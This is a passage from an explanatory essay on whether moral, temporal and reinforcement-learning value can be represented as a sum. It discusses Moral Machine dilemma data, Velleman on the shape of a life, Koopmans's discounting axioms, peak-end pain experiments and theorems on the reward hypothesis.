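Each session has 13 dilemmas, and most of them are close to being contrast cases. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, a dilemma about gender might set a woman and a female doctor against a man and a male doctor. Each session includes two dilemmas about each of six factors: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. These twelve dilemmas also vary at random in which group dies if the car stays on course, whether anyone is a passenger, and whether pedestrians are crossing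 legally. The remaining dilemma is completely random. The data therefore contain plenty of information on how age interacts with crossing illegally, but much less on how age interacts with the number of lives.

For each factor, the 2018 analysis reports how much more often people spared characters on one side than on the other, averaged over all the other factors. People spared the young more often than the old by 49 percentage points. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and for sparing more lives.

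These averages can be computed whether or not value is a sum, but using them as weights assumes that it is. If a factor raises the chance of being spared by 40 percentage points in half the dilemmas and lowers it by 10 in the other half, its average effect is 15 points, which is not its effect in any of the dilemmas. If the website had shown more dilemmas of the second kind, the average would have been lower even though people's judgments had not changed. Anyone who adds up the nine averages to predict judgments in a new dilemma makes the mistake that Kagan describes.

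Moral factors can also appear to interact in percentage data even when their underlying values simply add. On the Bradley–Terry curve from the opening section, one extra unit of value raises a 50 per cent chance by 23 percentage points but a 95 per cent chance by only 3. A proper test for interactions therefore has to fit a model of the underlying values.

### Additive voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, using 18,254,285 comparisons. In each model, the user's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of 23 features: the counts of 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether the characters are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. The more one outcome's utility exceeds another's, the more likely the user is to choose it.

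Averaging everyone's weights gives one list of 23 numbers, which a car could apply in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under this model many common voting rules would accept the option with the highest average utility. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the option that won a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten.

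Those figures show that averaging loses little. They are not evidence that moral factors add up, because the individual models also assume this. Most users answered too few comparisons to provide such evidence. The average was about 14, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 did so 92.4 per cent of the time. The food-donation project from the section on welfare functions did better with well-informed stakeholders, many of whom answered as many as 100 questions. Their models predicted roughly 90 per cent of choices.

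Noothigattu and colleagues also discuss a parallel project on kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. Each type has its own weight, so the effect of one characteristic can depend on the others in any way, and weights are added only across patients. When several plans match the largest possible number of patients, the one with the highest total weight is chosen.

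Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights measure how often people prefer one type to another, not how much benefit treatment brings. The spelling mistake and the drug dose in the opening section illustrate the same problem, and here it can change which plan gets the higher total. With weights of 9, 4 and 1, treating one patient of the first type and one of the third scores 10, while treating two of the second scores 8. With weights of 5, 4 and 1, which rank the types in the same order, the first plan scores only 6 and the second still scores 8.

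### What a neural network found

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested the sum against a neural network. They used the 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which both groups are pedestrians. Their basic model adds up a value for each character on a side, then applies one penalty if saving that side means swerving and another if its members are crossing illegally. It has 22 parameters, while the network has more than 3,000 and can represent almost any interaction. They trained each model on about four fifths of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

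| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the basic model) | 75.6% |
| Plus six group comparisons | 76.0% |
| Plus finer group comparisons | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

No model could get close to 100 per cent accuracy, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Always predicting the majority's answer would be right in only 80.4 per cent of cases. The basic sum achieves about 96 per cent of the network's improvement over guessing, and with small samples it predicts better than the network.

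The six group comparisons are interactions, although they look like ordinary extra terms. One applies when the choice is between humans and animals, and others when it is between old and young or between male and female. Each depends on everybody in both groups, so the value of saving one side depends on who is on the other. Agrawal and colleagues consider these terms at least as complex as twenty-way interactions between the original character counts. The later combinations are further interactions between a group comparison, the crossing signal and whether the car has to swerve.

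The first of these terms was needed because the basic model predicted badly when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The penalties for swerving and for breaking the law added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal. In one such dilemma, with 2,541 responses, the model predicted that 70 per cent would let the human die, but only 30 per cent did.

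Agrawal and colleagues found these errors by comparing the model with the network instead of with the raw data, where the largest discrepancies were often noise. For example, over 99 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats in one dilemma, compared with between 11 and 26 per cent in 44 similar dilemmas.

They also tried a more mechanical approach, in which they started with all two-way and three-way interactions among the original features and discarded those that were not significant. The model with the remaining 181 features was right 75.8 per cent of the time, which is less than the basic model achieved with just the six group comparisons. Someone who tested the additive model only by adding these small interactions would have concluded that it was missing almost nothing.

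The cleanest failure of the sum involves children. Some users chose between a girl and an old woman, and others faced the same choice with an adult woman added to each side. These are the percentages who saved the girl's side when the car was heading for it:

| The girl's side is crossing | Girl or old woman | Same, with a woman on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Legally | 89% | 87% |
| With no signal | 84% | 81% |
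| Illegally | 66% | 53% |

If the moral factors add up, the added woman cancels out, so the two numbers in each row should be equal whatever curve turns values into percentages. They are nearly equal in the first two rows but differ by 13 points in the third. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law but not adults, so the full penalty applies only when an adult is also crossing illegally. Adding a separate feature for this exception would be a legitimate way to redescribe the cases, and a sum would then fit the data.

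In a follow-up experiment, Agrawal and colleagues found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they expected one. But the supplementary table shows these differences in the opposite direction from the original data, perhaps because two column headings are swapped.

Criminals do not get the bonus that other humans get over animals. In a second experiment, 63 to 78 per cent of participants saved a criminal rather than a dog, compared with 79 to 91 per cent for other people. These percentages alone don't show an interaction, because a sum that gives criminals a low value would also fit them. The evidence for an interaction is that the model already gave criminals a low value and still made errors in choices between criminals and animals.

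Finally, people read a missing crossing signal differently depending on who is in danger. With no signal, 51 per cent saved a woman in the car's path at the expense of a man, almost exactly the average of the figures for legal and illegal crossing. Only 19 per cent saved a man in the car's path at the expense of a woman, compared with an average of 39. The same happened with athletes and large people, and a third experiment confirmed both patterns. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people assume the person they value less was probably breaking the law.

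A later paper, *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), automates parts of this procedure but applies it to choices between options with several attributes rather than to moral dilemmas.

### Which interactions to keep

Kagan asks what makes acts right or wrong, while these data measure what people think. An interaction in people's judgments may reflect a moral distinction or a prejudice. Holding children less responsible than adults is easy to defend, and the law often does so. Giving women but not men the benefit of the doubt is much harder to defend. A flexible model trained to predict people's judgments reproduces both kinds of interaction.

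Restricting the model to a sum doesn't remove the prejudice either, because a sum can still give men and women different weights. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow the public on this, but those who don't should expect to have to explain themselves if a car kills a child.

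The public may not want cars to treat people differently by age, gender or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment comes from the Moral Machine's trolley-style choices. If they are right, the weights for these traits partly reflect how the questions were asked, and adding interactions would only reproduce the effects of that format more accurately.

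## Adding up the moments of a life

A life consists of days much as a society consists of people, so the simplest way to measure the goodness of a life is to add up the goodness of its days. Objections about fairness between people don't apply to this sum, because the same person bears the losses and enjoys the gains. But most people care about the order in which good and bad days come, and the sum ignores it.

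In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1991) describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. We can match every moment of one life with an equally good moment of the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still find the first life better.

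### Order and story

If the four quarters of a rising life have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of a declining life have the values 8, 6, 4 and 2, both lives add up to 20. Anyone who prefers the rising life must therefore reject the plain sum, but they could still use a weighted sum, which is also additive. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the quarters, the rising life scores 60 and the declining life 40. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed a view of this kind, on which events late in life naturally count for more.

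Velleman argues against weighting moments by when in life they occur. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his own life and can have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent, but would care if he also knew that the later success would follow a slow rise and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall. Readers of a biography also don't usually conclude from its opening chapters that there is a limit to how badly the life can turn out, yet weights imply that a happy enough childhood can make up for later misery.

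Velleman thinks the story of a life matters, and that the trend captures only part of it. Suppose the first ten years of your marriage are unhappy. In one life you divorce, remarry happily and regard those years as wasted. In another, the same marriage becomes happy, and you regard the bad years as its foundation. Your wellbeing at each moment could be the same in both lives, yet Velleman thinks the second life may be better. If so, no formula that uses only moment-by-moment wellbeing can be right, whatever its weights, because its inputs are the same for both lives.

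### Replies on behalf of the sum

One reply is that people who prefer the rising life may be assuming that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood, in which case the totals aren't equal. Velleman answers that people wouldn't explain their preference this way, but would just say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Such explanations are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they prefer something.

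Heathwood mentions a related reply by the philosopher Fred Feldman, that an upward trend and variety usually have good effects, and this may be enough to explain why we value them. Someone whose life is improving has hope, for instance, and hope is pleasant while it lasts, so the value of the trend is already included in the value of the moments. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the general view that a life's value depends only on the value of each of its moments, and develops an account of momentary wellbeing meant to answer objections like Velleman's.

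Velleman denies that we prefer the rising life only because it makes a better story. In his view, the story need not be more enjoyable to hear, but it describes a better life. Richard Kraut, in a later chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding up the good and subtracting the bad, and thinks that narrative matters only when it affects our experience. On that view, the two lives with the unhappy marriage are equally good if they feel equally good throughout. That isn't absurd, because a person who was just as happy every day could regret only the order of events.

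Adding up the moments would also still work if later events could change the value of earlier ones. The bad years would be less bad in the life where the marriage recovers, and the revised values would add up to the right total. Velleman replies that a person's well-being at a moment depends only on facts about that moment. We don't say that someone's deprived youth was less bad because the hopes they had then came true decades later. Like Moore in his account of organic unities, Velleman keeps the value of the parts constant and attributes the difference between the two lives to the value of the whole.

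Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that a life is better if it improves over time, but asks what explains this before asking what it teaches us about value. That seems the right order, because the explanation determines whether a sum over moments can account for the difference. It can if the difference comes from the hope and dread people feel at particular moments, but not if it comes from the story those moments form together.

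Velleman argues that we judge a moment in a restricted context, as we judge somebody's finances. Two people with the same assets are equally well off financially, even if one is too ill to enjoy the money. We therefore can't add a person's financial, physical and emotional wellbeing to get their overall wellbeing. Judgments about a moment similarly ignore how it interacts with other moments.

Velleman therefore concludes that no sequence of moments can be better for a cow than another. He assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as existing over time, so it can't care about sequences. He welcomes this conclusion because it explains why death harms people but not cows. But it also implies that an hour of pain is no worse for a cow than a minute of the same pain, which is harder to believe than anything implied by adding up the moments.

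### Koopmans's axioms

Economists start from rankings of whole streams of consumption and ask when a sum can represent them. Their standard formula is *discounted utility*,

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

where xₜ is consumption in period t and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. It has the same form as the discounted return in reinforcement learning. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937 but called it completely arbitrary to assume that people maximize such a total, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the formula a foundation by deriving impatience from simple postulates.

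Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected the technical errors in Koopmans's work. In their version, two axioms do most of the work:

- *Initial-tradeoff independence*: the ranking of what happens in the first two periods never depends on what happens later.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams begin with the same consumption, removing that period from both and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't change their ranking.

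The other conditions are that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, that the first period matters, that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, and that the very remote future makes little difference.

Initial-tradeoff independence is the axiom of separability across time. It covers only periods 1 and 2, but stationarity extends it to later periods, because removing a first period that two streams share turns a comparison between periods 2 and 3 into one between periods 1 and 2. Every neighbouring pair is therefore separable, so by Gorman's overlap theorem from the opening section, the value of a stream is a sum with one term for each period. Since delaying two streams equally doesn't change their ranking, each term must also equal the previous one multiplied by a fixed number ρ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If ρ were 1 or more, the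 weight on later periods would never shrink, so ρ must be below 1, and the axioms therefore imply impatience without assuming it.

Koopmans's basic postulates are weaker. One, as stated in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, requires that the ranking of first periods not depend on the rest of the stream, and that the ranking of the rest not depend on the first period. This doesn't guarantee that a stream's value is a sum over periods. Suppose the value of a stream is today's consumption plus the square root of the value of everything after today. Then a person choosing between one unit today and three tomorrow can become less patient when the future after tomorrow improves. If everything after tomorrow is worth 0, they will wait (√3 = 1.73 against 1), but if it is worth 16, they will take the unit today (1 + √4 = 3 against √(3 + 4) = 2.65).

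In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) points out that the 1960 work allows the discount rate to vary with the path in this way. Becker and Boyd, who survey such *recursive* functions, write that economists preferred additive utility for its mathematical simplicity and set aside the question of whether it was plausible.

Koopmans's axioms apply to infinite streams, but Mongin and Pivato derive the discounted sum for finite ones. Most empirical critics have focused on stationarity. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 31 days to one in 30, violates stationarity. That alone doesn't count against adding, since a sum with different weights can represent both preferences.

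### Habit, variety and the integral

Frederick and colleagues point out that Koopmans and Samuelson both doubted that periods are independent. Samuelson observed that the wine he drank yesterday could affect how he chose between wine and milk today. Habit violates separability across time, as when someone used to good wine stops enjoying cheap wine. A taste for variety, like that of the diner in the opening section, also violates it.

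Frederick and colleagues distinguish two assumptions behind the discounted sum. *Consumption independence* means that what we consume at other times doesn't affect how well off we are now. *Utility independence* means that the pattern of good and bad periods doesn't matter, apart from discounting. Habit and a taste for variety violate the first assumption. Someone who prefers a steady life to one of ups and downs with the same discounted total violates the second. Redescribing the meals can restore consumption independence but not utility independence.

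Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, redescribe everything at once. Whether a strenuous walk is better than a book in the afternoon depends on whether you played tennis in the morning. They therefore add up *instant utility*, which is how good or bad each moment feels, instead of activities. A walk after tennis feels worse, so its instant utility already reflects the tennis. They propose three axioms for the total utility of an experience:

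- Adding a neutral stretch, which feels neither good nor bad, doesn't change the total.
- Raising instant utility at some moments never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The last axiom is separability across time. Given continuity, the three axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by the integral over time of v(instant utility), where v never decreases and v(0) = 0. To prove this, Kahneman and colleagues divide the time into three or more equal stretches and use Gorman's results to obtain a sum. The terms are all alike because, by the neutral-stretch axiom, a good hour followed by neutral hours is worth the same as neutral hours followed by that good hour.

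The function v is necessary because the scale of instant utility may show only which moments feel better, not by how much. A pain of 8 for one minute might be worse than a pain of 4 for two minutes. A further axiom makes v unnecessary. It requires that the ranking of two experiences stay the same if we raise instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in both. The total is then the area under the curve of instant utility over time.

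Such an integral depends only on how much time a person spends at each level, so Velleman's two lives get the same total. Velleman can avoid this result by denying the separability axiom, because how much a successful decade adds may depend on the decades before it. In the marriage example, Velleman has to reject the more basic assumption that a record of instant utility contains everything relevant. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) also raises philosophical problems for separability and for the neutral treatment of time. Kahneman and colleagues limit their claim to situations where we have already decided that how an experience feels is a relevant standard. That standard is reasonable for a medical procedure, but much less so for a marriage.

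### Cold water and colonoscopies

People do not judge their own past experiences by adding up how they felt at each moment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), subjects held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to 15 °C. Most subjects found this less painful, but it still hurt. Half the subjects did the long trial first. After both trials, all of them chose which one to repeat.

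*Back to Bentham?* reports that 22 of 32 subjects (69 per cent) chose the long trial. Of the 21 whose pain fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra half minute, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new subjects who did not have to rate their pain, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

The *peak-end rule* predicts this result. Under this rule, people remember an experience as about as bad as the average of its worst moment and its end. For the 21 subjects, average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45, although the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. The rule leaves out the experience's duration, an omission psychologists call *duration neglect*.

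Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found the same pattern with 16 short films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about 120 seconds. The average of peak and end correlated with later ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, duration correlated with the ratings at only 0.06 and −0.02, respectively.

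Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital, who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Patients' later ratings of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak and end discomfort, but at only 0.03 with duration. The physicians' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic also had little relation to duration, with a correlation of 0.05.

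In a larger trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier and Kahneman randomly assigned half to a longer procedure, in which the physician left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Patients given the longer procedure rated the whole experience as significantly less bad than the other patients did. The researchers wanted to know whether a less unpleasant memory of the procedure would make patients more willing to have further examinations.

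The effect also occurs with noise. Subjects preferred to repeat ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels rather than the ten seconds alone, and they kept this preference over ten decisions. But Kahneman and colleagues caution that all these episodes were short, the subjects were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain.

The peak-end rule is also incomplete. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, compared sequences of painful stimuli with the same total:

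| Intensity of pain | Total | Average of peak and end | How painful people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 | 6 | Most |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4 | Less |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 20 | 4 | Least |

The rule explains why increasing pain seems worst but not why decreasing pain seems better than constant pain. People apparently respond to the trend as well.

### Whether memory or the sum is at fault

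The subjects' choice in the cold-water experiment was almost certainly due to faulty memory. When people see two such episodes described side by side, they nearly always choose the shorter one, but when they judge episodes one at a time, most follow the peak-end rule. The subjects took their hands out as soon as they could, and interviews gave no sign that they wanted more pain. People also agree that duration matters once it is pointed out to them, so the subjects would probably regard their choice as a mistake.

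But the subjects violated a principle much weaker than additivity, that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman compare it to a principle of logic. Many non-additive rules respect it. For example, we could measure how bad an episode is by its total pain plus the pain of its worst moment. More pain would always make the episode worse, but how much worse would depend on the other moments. The cold-water results are not evidence against such a rule.

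Fredrickson and Kahneman have a separate argument for adding, which uses a series of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections is already adding. This is convincing for injections because nothing links one to the next, but Velleman's examples are about linked moments.

The case that value itself isn't additive is stronger when the totals are equal. Someone who finds increasing pain worse than decreasing pain isn't choosing more pain over less, and may be making the same judgment as Velleman's readers, who see both lives at once and still prefer the one that improves. Frederick and colleagues observe more generally that people don't regard their departures from discounted utility as errors.

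Even so, nobody can imagine all the days of an eighty-year life. We probably represent it by a few moments, including the last ones. The peak-end rule gives 8 to the life with quarters of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and 5 to the same life in reverse, so the rising life would seem better to us even if it weren't. This considerably weakens the argument from trends, but it doesn't affect the argument from the two marriages, in which the peaks, the endings and every other moment are equally good.

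Doctors could use the peak-end rule. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether they should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the episode less bad. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Someone who adds up moments can approve of an extra minute of mild discomfort, as long as the sum includes the rest of the patient's life. Less dread before the next examination, or a cancer caught early, could easily outweigh that minute.

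### Dating the value of a longer life

In *Population, separability, and discounting*, a seminar at the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher John Broome argues that discounting future wellbeing makes sense only if all wellbeing has a date, because economists have to know when wellbeing occurs to discount it. This implies separability across times, which makes it hard to account properly for the value of extending a life.

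In one outcome, Ann lives from 2000 to 2080 with a wellbeing of 5 each year. In another, she dies in 2040, and Bob is born then and lives for 40 years at the same level. In both outcomes, exactly one person is alive at every date, with a wellbeing of 5. If we judge each date separately, the outcomes are equally good, so giving Ann another 40 years is no better than replacing her with Bob.

Total utilitarians accept this, since both outcomes add up to 400. A critical-level utilitarian who subtracts 100 for each life prefers the longer life, which scores 400 − 100 = 300, to the two shorter ones, which score 2 × (200 − 100) = 200. But this calculation depends on whether the person alive in 2050 was already alive in 2030, so the dates are no longer separable. Subtracting 2 for each *year* of life would restore separability, but both outcomes would then tie at 240. An extra year at a level of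 1 would also count as a loss, although it is good for the person who lives it.

A critical-level utilitarian who discounts must also decide when to subtract the critical level of 100, because subtracting it at birth, at death or gradually over the life gives different totals. Broome concludes that accepting any theory of discounting means accepting a particular ethics of population. Velleman's view creates a similar problem. If a marriage recovers and redeems ten bad years, an economist could not assign the gain to any particular year.

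## Reward as a sum over time steps

In reinforcement learning, the learning system, or *agent*, receives a separate reward at each time step, so every gain has to be assigned to a particular step. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of these rewards. If Sutton is right, anyone who wants an agent to pursue a goal only has to find the right reward for each step. Velleman's marriage example casts doubt on whether every goal can be divided into rewards for separate steps.

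*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are finite sequences of steps, each made up of an observation and an action. Since actions have uncertain results, the ranking also has to cover gambles over histories. The environment determines which histories can occur, but not how good they are.

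### The five axioms

The first four conditions are the usual axioms of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
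- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold exactly when there is a utility u(h) for each history h such that gambles over histories rank by their expected utility. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. The axioms don't relate a history's utility to its individual steps, so two histories that differ only in their last step could have unrelated utilities.

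The fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, supplies the connection. Write t·A for a step t followed by A. The axiom says that each step t has a discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for any A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two histories may therefore shrink the difference in their value, but only by a factor that t alone determines. Bowling and colleagues express this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles make A and B equally likely and include t half the time, so they differ only in whether t delays A or B. Indifference means that it doesn't matter which one t delays, even if A is much better than B.

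The sum follows in one line. Let B be the empty history and call u(t) the reward r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

and applying it again to A, step by step, gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. Conversely, any total of this form satisfies all five axioms. A goal therefore has a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, if and only if it satisfies them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this settles the hypothesis. It does settle which rankings have a Markov reward, though not how many of the goals people actually have are rankings of that kind.

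The theorem also allows one type of interaction between steps, because the discount factor can vary from step to step. Suppose the first step is to stay in a game or quit, and the second step has a reward of 5 or 0. If staying has a discount factor of 1 and quitting has a discount factor of 0, the reward of 5 adds 5 to the total after staying and nothing after quitting. The total is additively separable, in the sense defined in the opening section, only if the discount factor is the same for every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the fifth axiom with a single fixed factor, which rules out this interaction.

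### Memorylessness and additivity

A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar result from a condition that is easier to grasp. Under *memorylessness*, A is at least as good as B if and only if t·A is at least as good as t·B. This condition concerns only order, but applying it to gambles as well makes it much stronger. If u(t·A) and u(A) rank all gambles the same way, they can differ only in their unit and zero point, so u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A) for some positive multiplier m(t). Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness amounts to their fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on the discount factor. The one complication is a discount factor of 0, which occurs when all futures are equally good, as after quitting the game.

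To get a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call *additivity*. It requires the preference between two gambles to stay the same when we change the past in one branch of both gambles and leave the other branch as it was. Suppose L is better than M by 4 and K is better than N by 3. An even chance of L or N is then better than an even chance of M or K, because the advantage of 4 outweighs the disadvantage of 3. If we now put a step with a multiplier of 0.5 in front of L and M, L is still better than M, as memorylessness requires, but only by 2, so the second gamble becomes better. Additivity rules out this reversal, so an agent that discounts the future violates it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, however, that we can represent a discount as a chance that the interaction ends after each step.

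Deriving reward as a sum over time steps required new axioms because the Debreu–Gorman theorem applies only when every combination of parts is possible. Here the parts are time steps, and most combinations of them are impossible. For example, a robot that has just walked into the kitchen can't begin its next step in the garden.

Under a still stronger axiom, only the first and last states of a history matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

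### Coffee, then tea

Suppose a person's first coffee of the morning is worth 1 and a second adds nothing, while tea is worth 1 whether or not they have had coffee. Coffee followed by tea is worth 2, and two coffees are worth 1.

Tea and coffee tie on their own, so by the fifth axiom they must also tie after a coffee, whatever the discount factor. But coffee then tea is worth 2, while coffee then coffee is worth 1. To match these values with a sum of rewards, coffee and tea would each need a reward of 1, their value when nothing else happens. If γ is the discount factor after a coffee, both sequences would then be worth 1 + γ, so γ would have to be both 1 and 0. As with the two dinners in the opening section, rescaling the values can't help, because the ranking of tea and coffee changes after a coffee.

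The sum returns if the state includes whether the person has had a coffee:

| Reward for | No coffee yet | Has had coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 1 | 1 |

With no discounting, coffee then tea is now worth 1 + 1 = 2 and coffee then coffee is worth 1 + 0 = 1. Each reward depends only on the current step, because the description of that step now includes the relevant part of the past. Including it takes only one yes-or-no fact, however long the morning lasts.

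The agent also has to know whether it has already had coffee. Suppose the first coffee is worth 1.5 instead, so that the best two drinks are one of each, for a total of 2.5. An agent that can't tell whether it has had coffee must follow the same rule for both drinks. It gets 1.5 if it always chooses coffee and 2 if it always chooses tea. Its best rule is to choose coffee with probability 1/3, which gives about 2.17 on average. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does. The reward can then be Markov for the designer, but the agent may lack the information it needs to maximize that reward.

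### Reward as a change in utility

A general version of this remedy works for any goal that satisfies the first four axioms. After a history h, let the reward for step t be the change it makes to the utility of the whole history:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the utility of the complete history is left. In the café, a second coffee earns 1 − 1 = 0, and tea after a coffee earns 2 − 1 = 1, as in the table.

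Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but that computing the reward may require remembering the entire past. With ten drinks on the menu and 20 visits to the café, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, each with its own utility. Writing utility as such a sum saves no work, because we have to know the utility of every history before we can calculate the reward for any visit. The value of a step also still depends on the past, since the same coffee earns 1 in one history and 0 in another. Like the sum over binary digits in the opening section, this sum shows only that numbers with the right total exist.

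Useful cases lie between remembering one fact and remembering everything. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least an agent has to remember. Two histories can share an entry in memory if they leave the world in the same state, if every plan for the future is equally good after either, and if both remain true after any further step they share. If we count only value still to come, "coffee then tea" and "coffee then coffee" can share an entry, because after either, a coffee is worth 0 and a tea is worth 1. Merging histories this way leaves two entries, one for each column of the table.

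Haskell proves that the agent needs at least this much memory to evaluate its plans one step at a time. But this evaluation need not be a sum, because Haskell allows many other ways of combining the present with the future. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the memory is small. For a person whose every experience changes the value of all later ones, the memory would have to distinguish every possible history.

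### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Designers often start from the behaviour they want rather than from a ranking of histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether there is always a Markov reward that produces that behaviour. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The designer can specify a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes examples that no Markov reward can express.

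Consider a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. The total reward of a policy is what it earns in the first room plus what it earns in the second, so

(red, blue) + (blue, red) = (red, red) + (blue, blue).

If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the left side is twice the maximum, so the other two policies must earn the maximum as well. The robot then has no reason to avoid them. Similarly, no reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position, because the reward for moving north can't depend on whether the robot moved north before.

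Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the one acceptable policy differs from another only in a state the robot never reaches. Both policies always earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one of them. Bowling and colleagues reply that policies which lead to identical histories should count as equally good. This reply is convincing if the designer cares about what happens. The task with the two buttons is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. It violates the fifth axiom, since the better second press is blue after red and red after blue. Adding the last button pressed to the state removes the violation.

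A less demanding goal can also make a task expressible. Suppose the designer also accepts pressing red in both rooms, and requires only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. Then rewarding red more than blue is enough. The three acceptable policies don't all earn the same, but each earns more than pressing blue twice.

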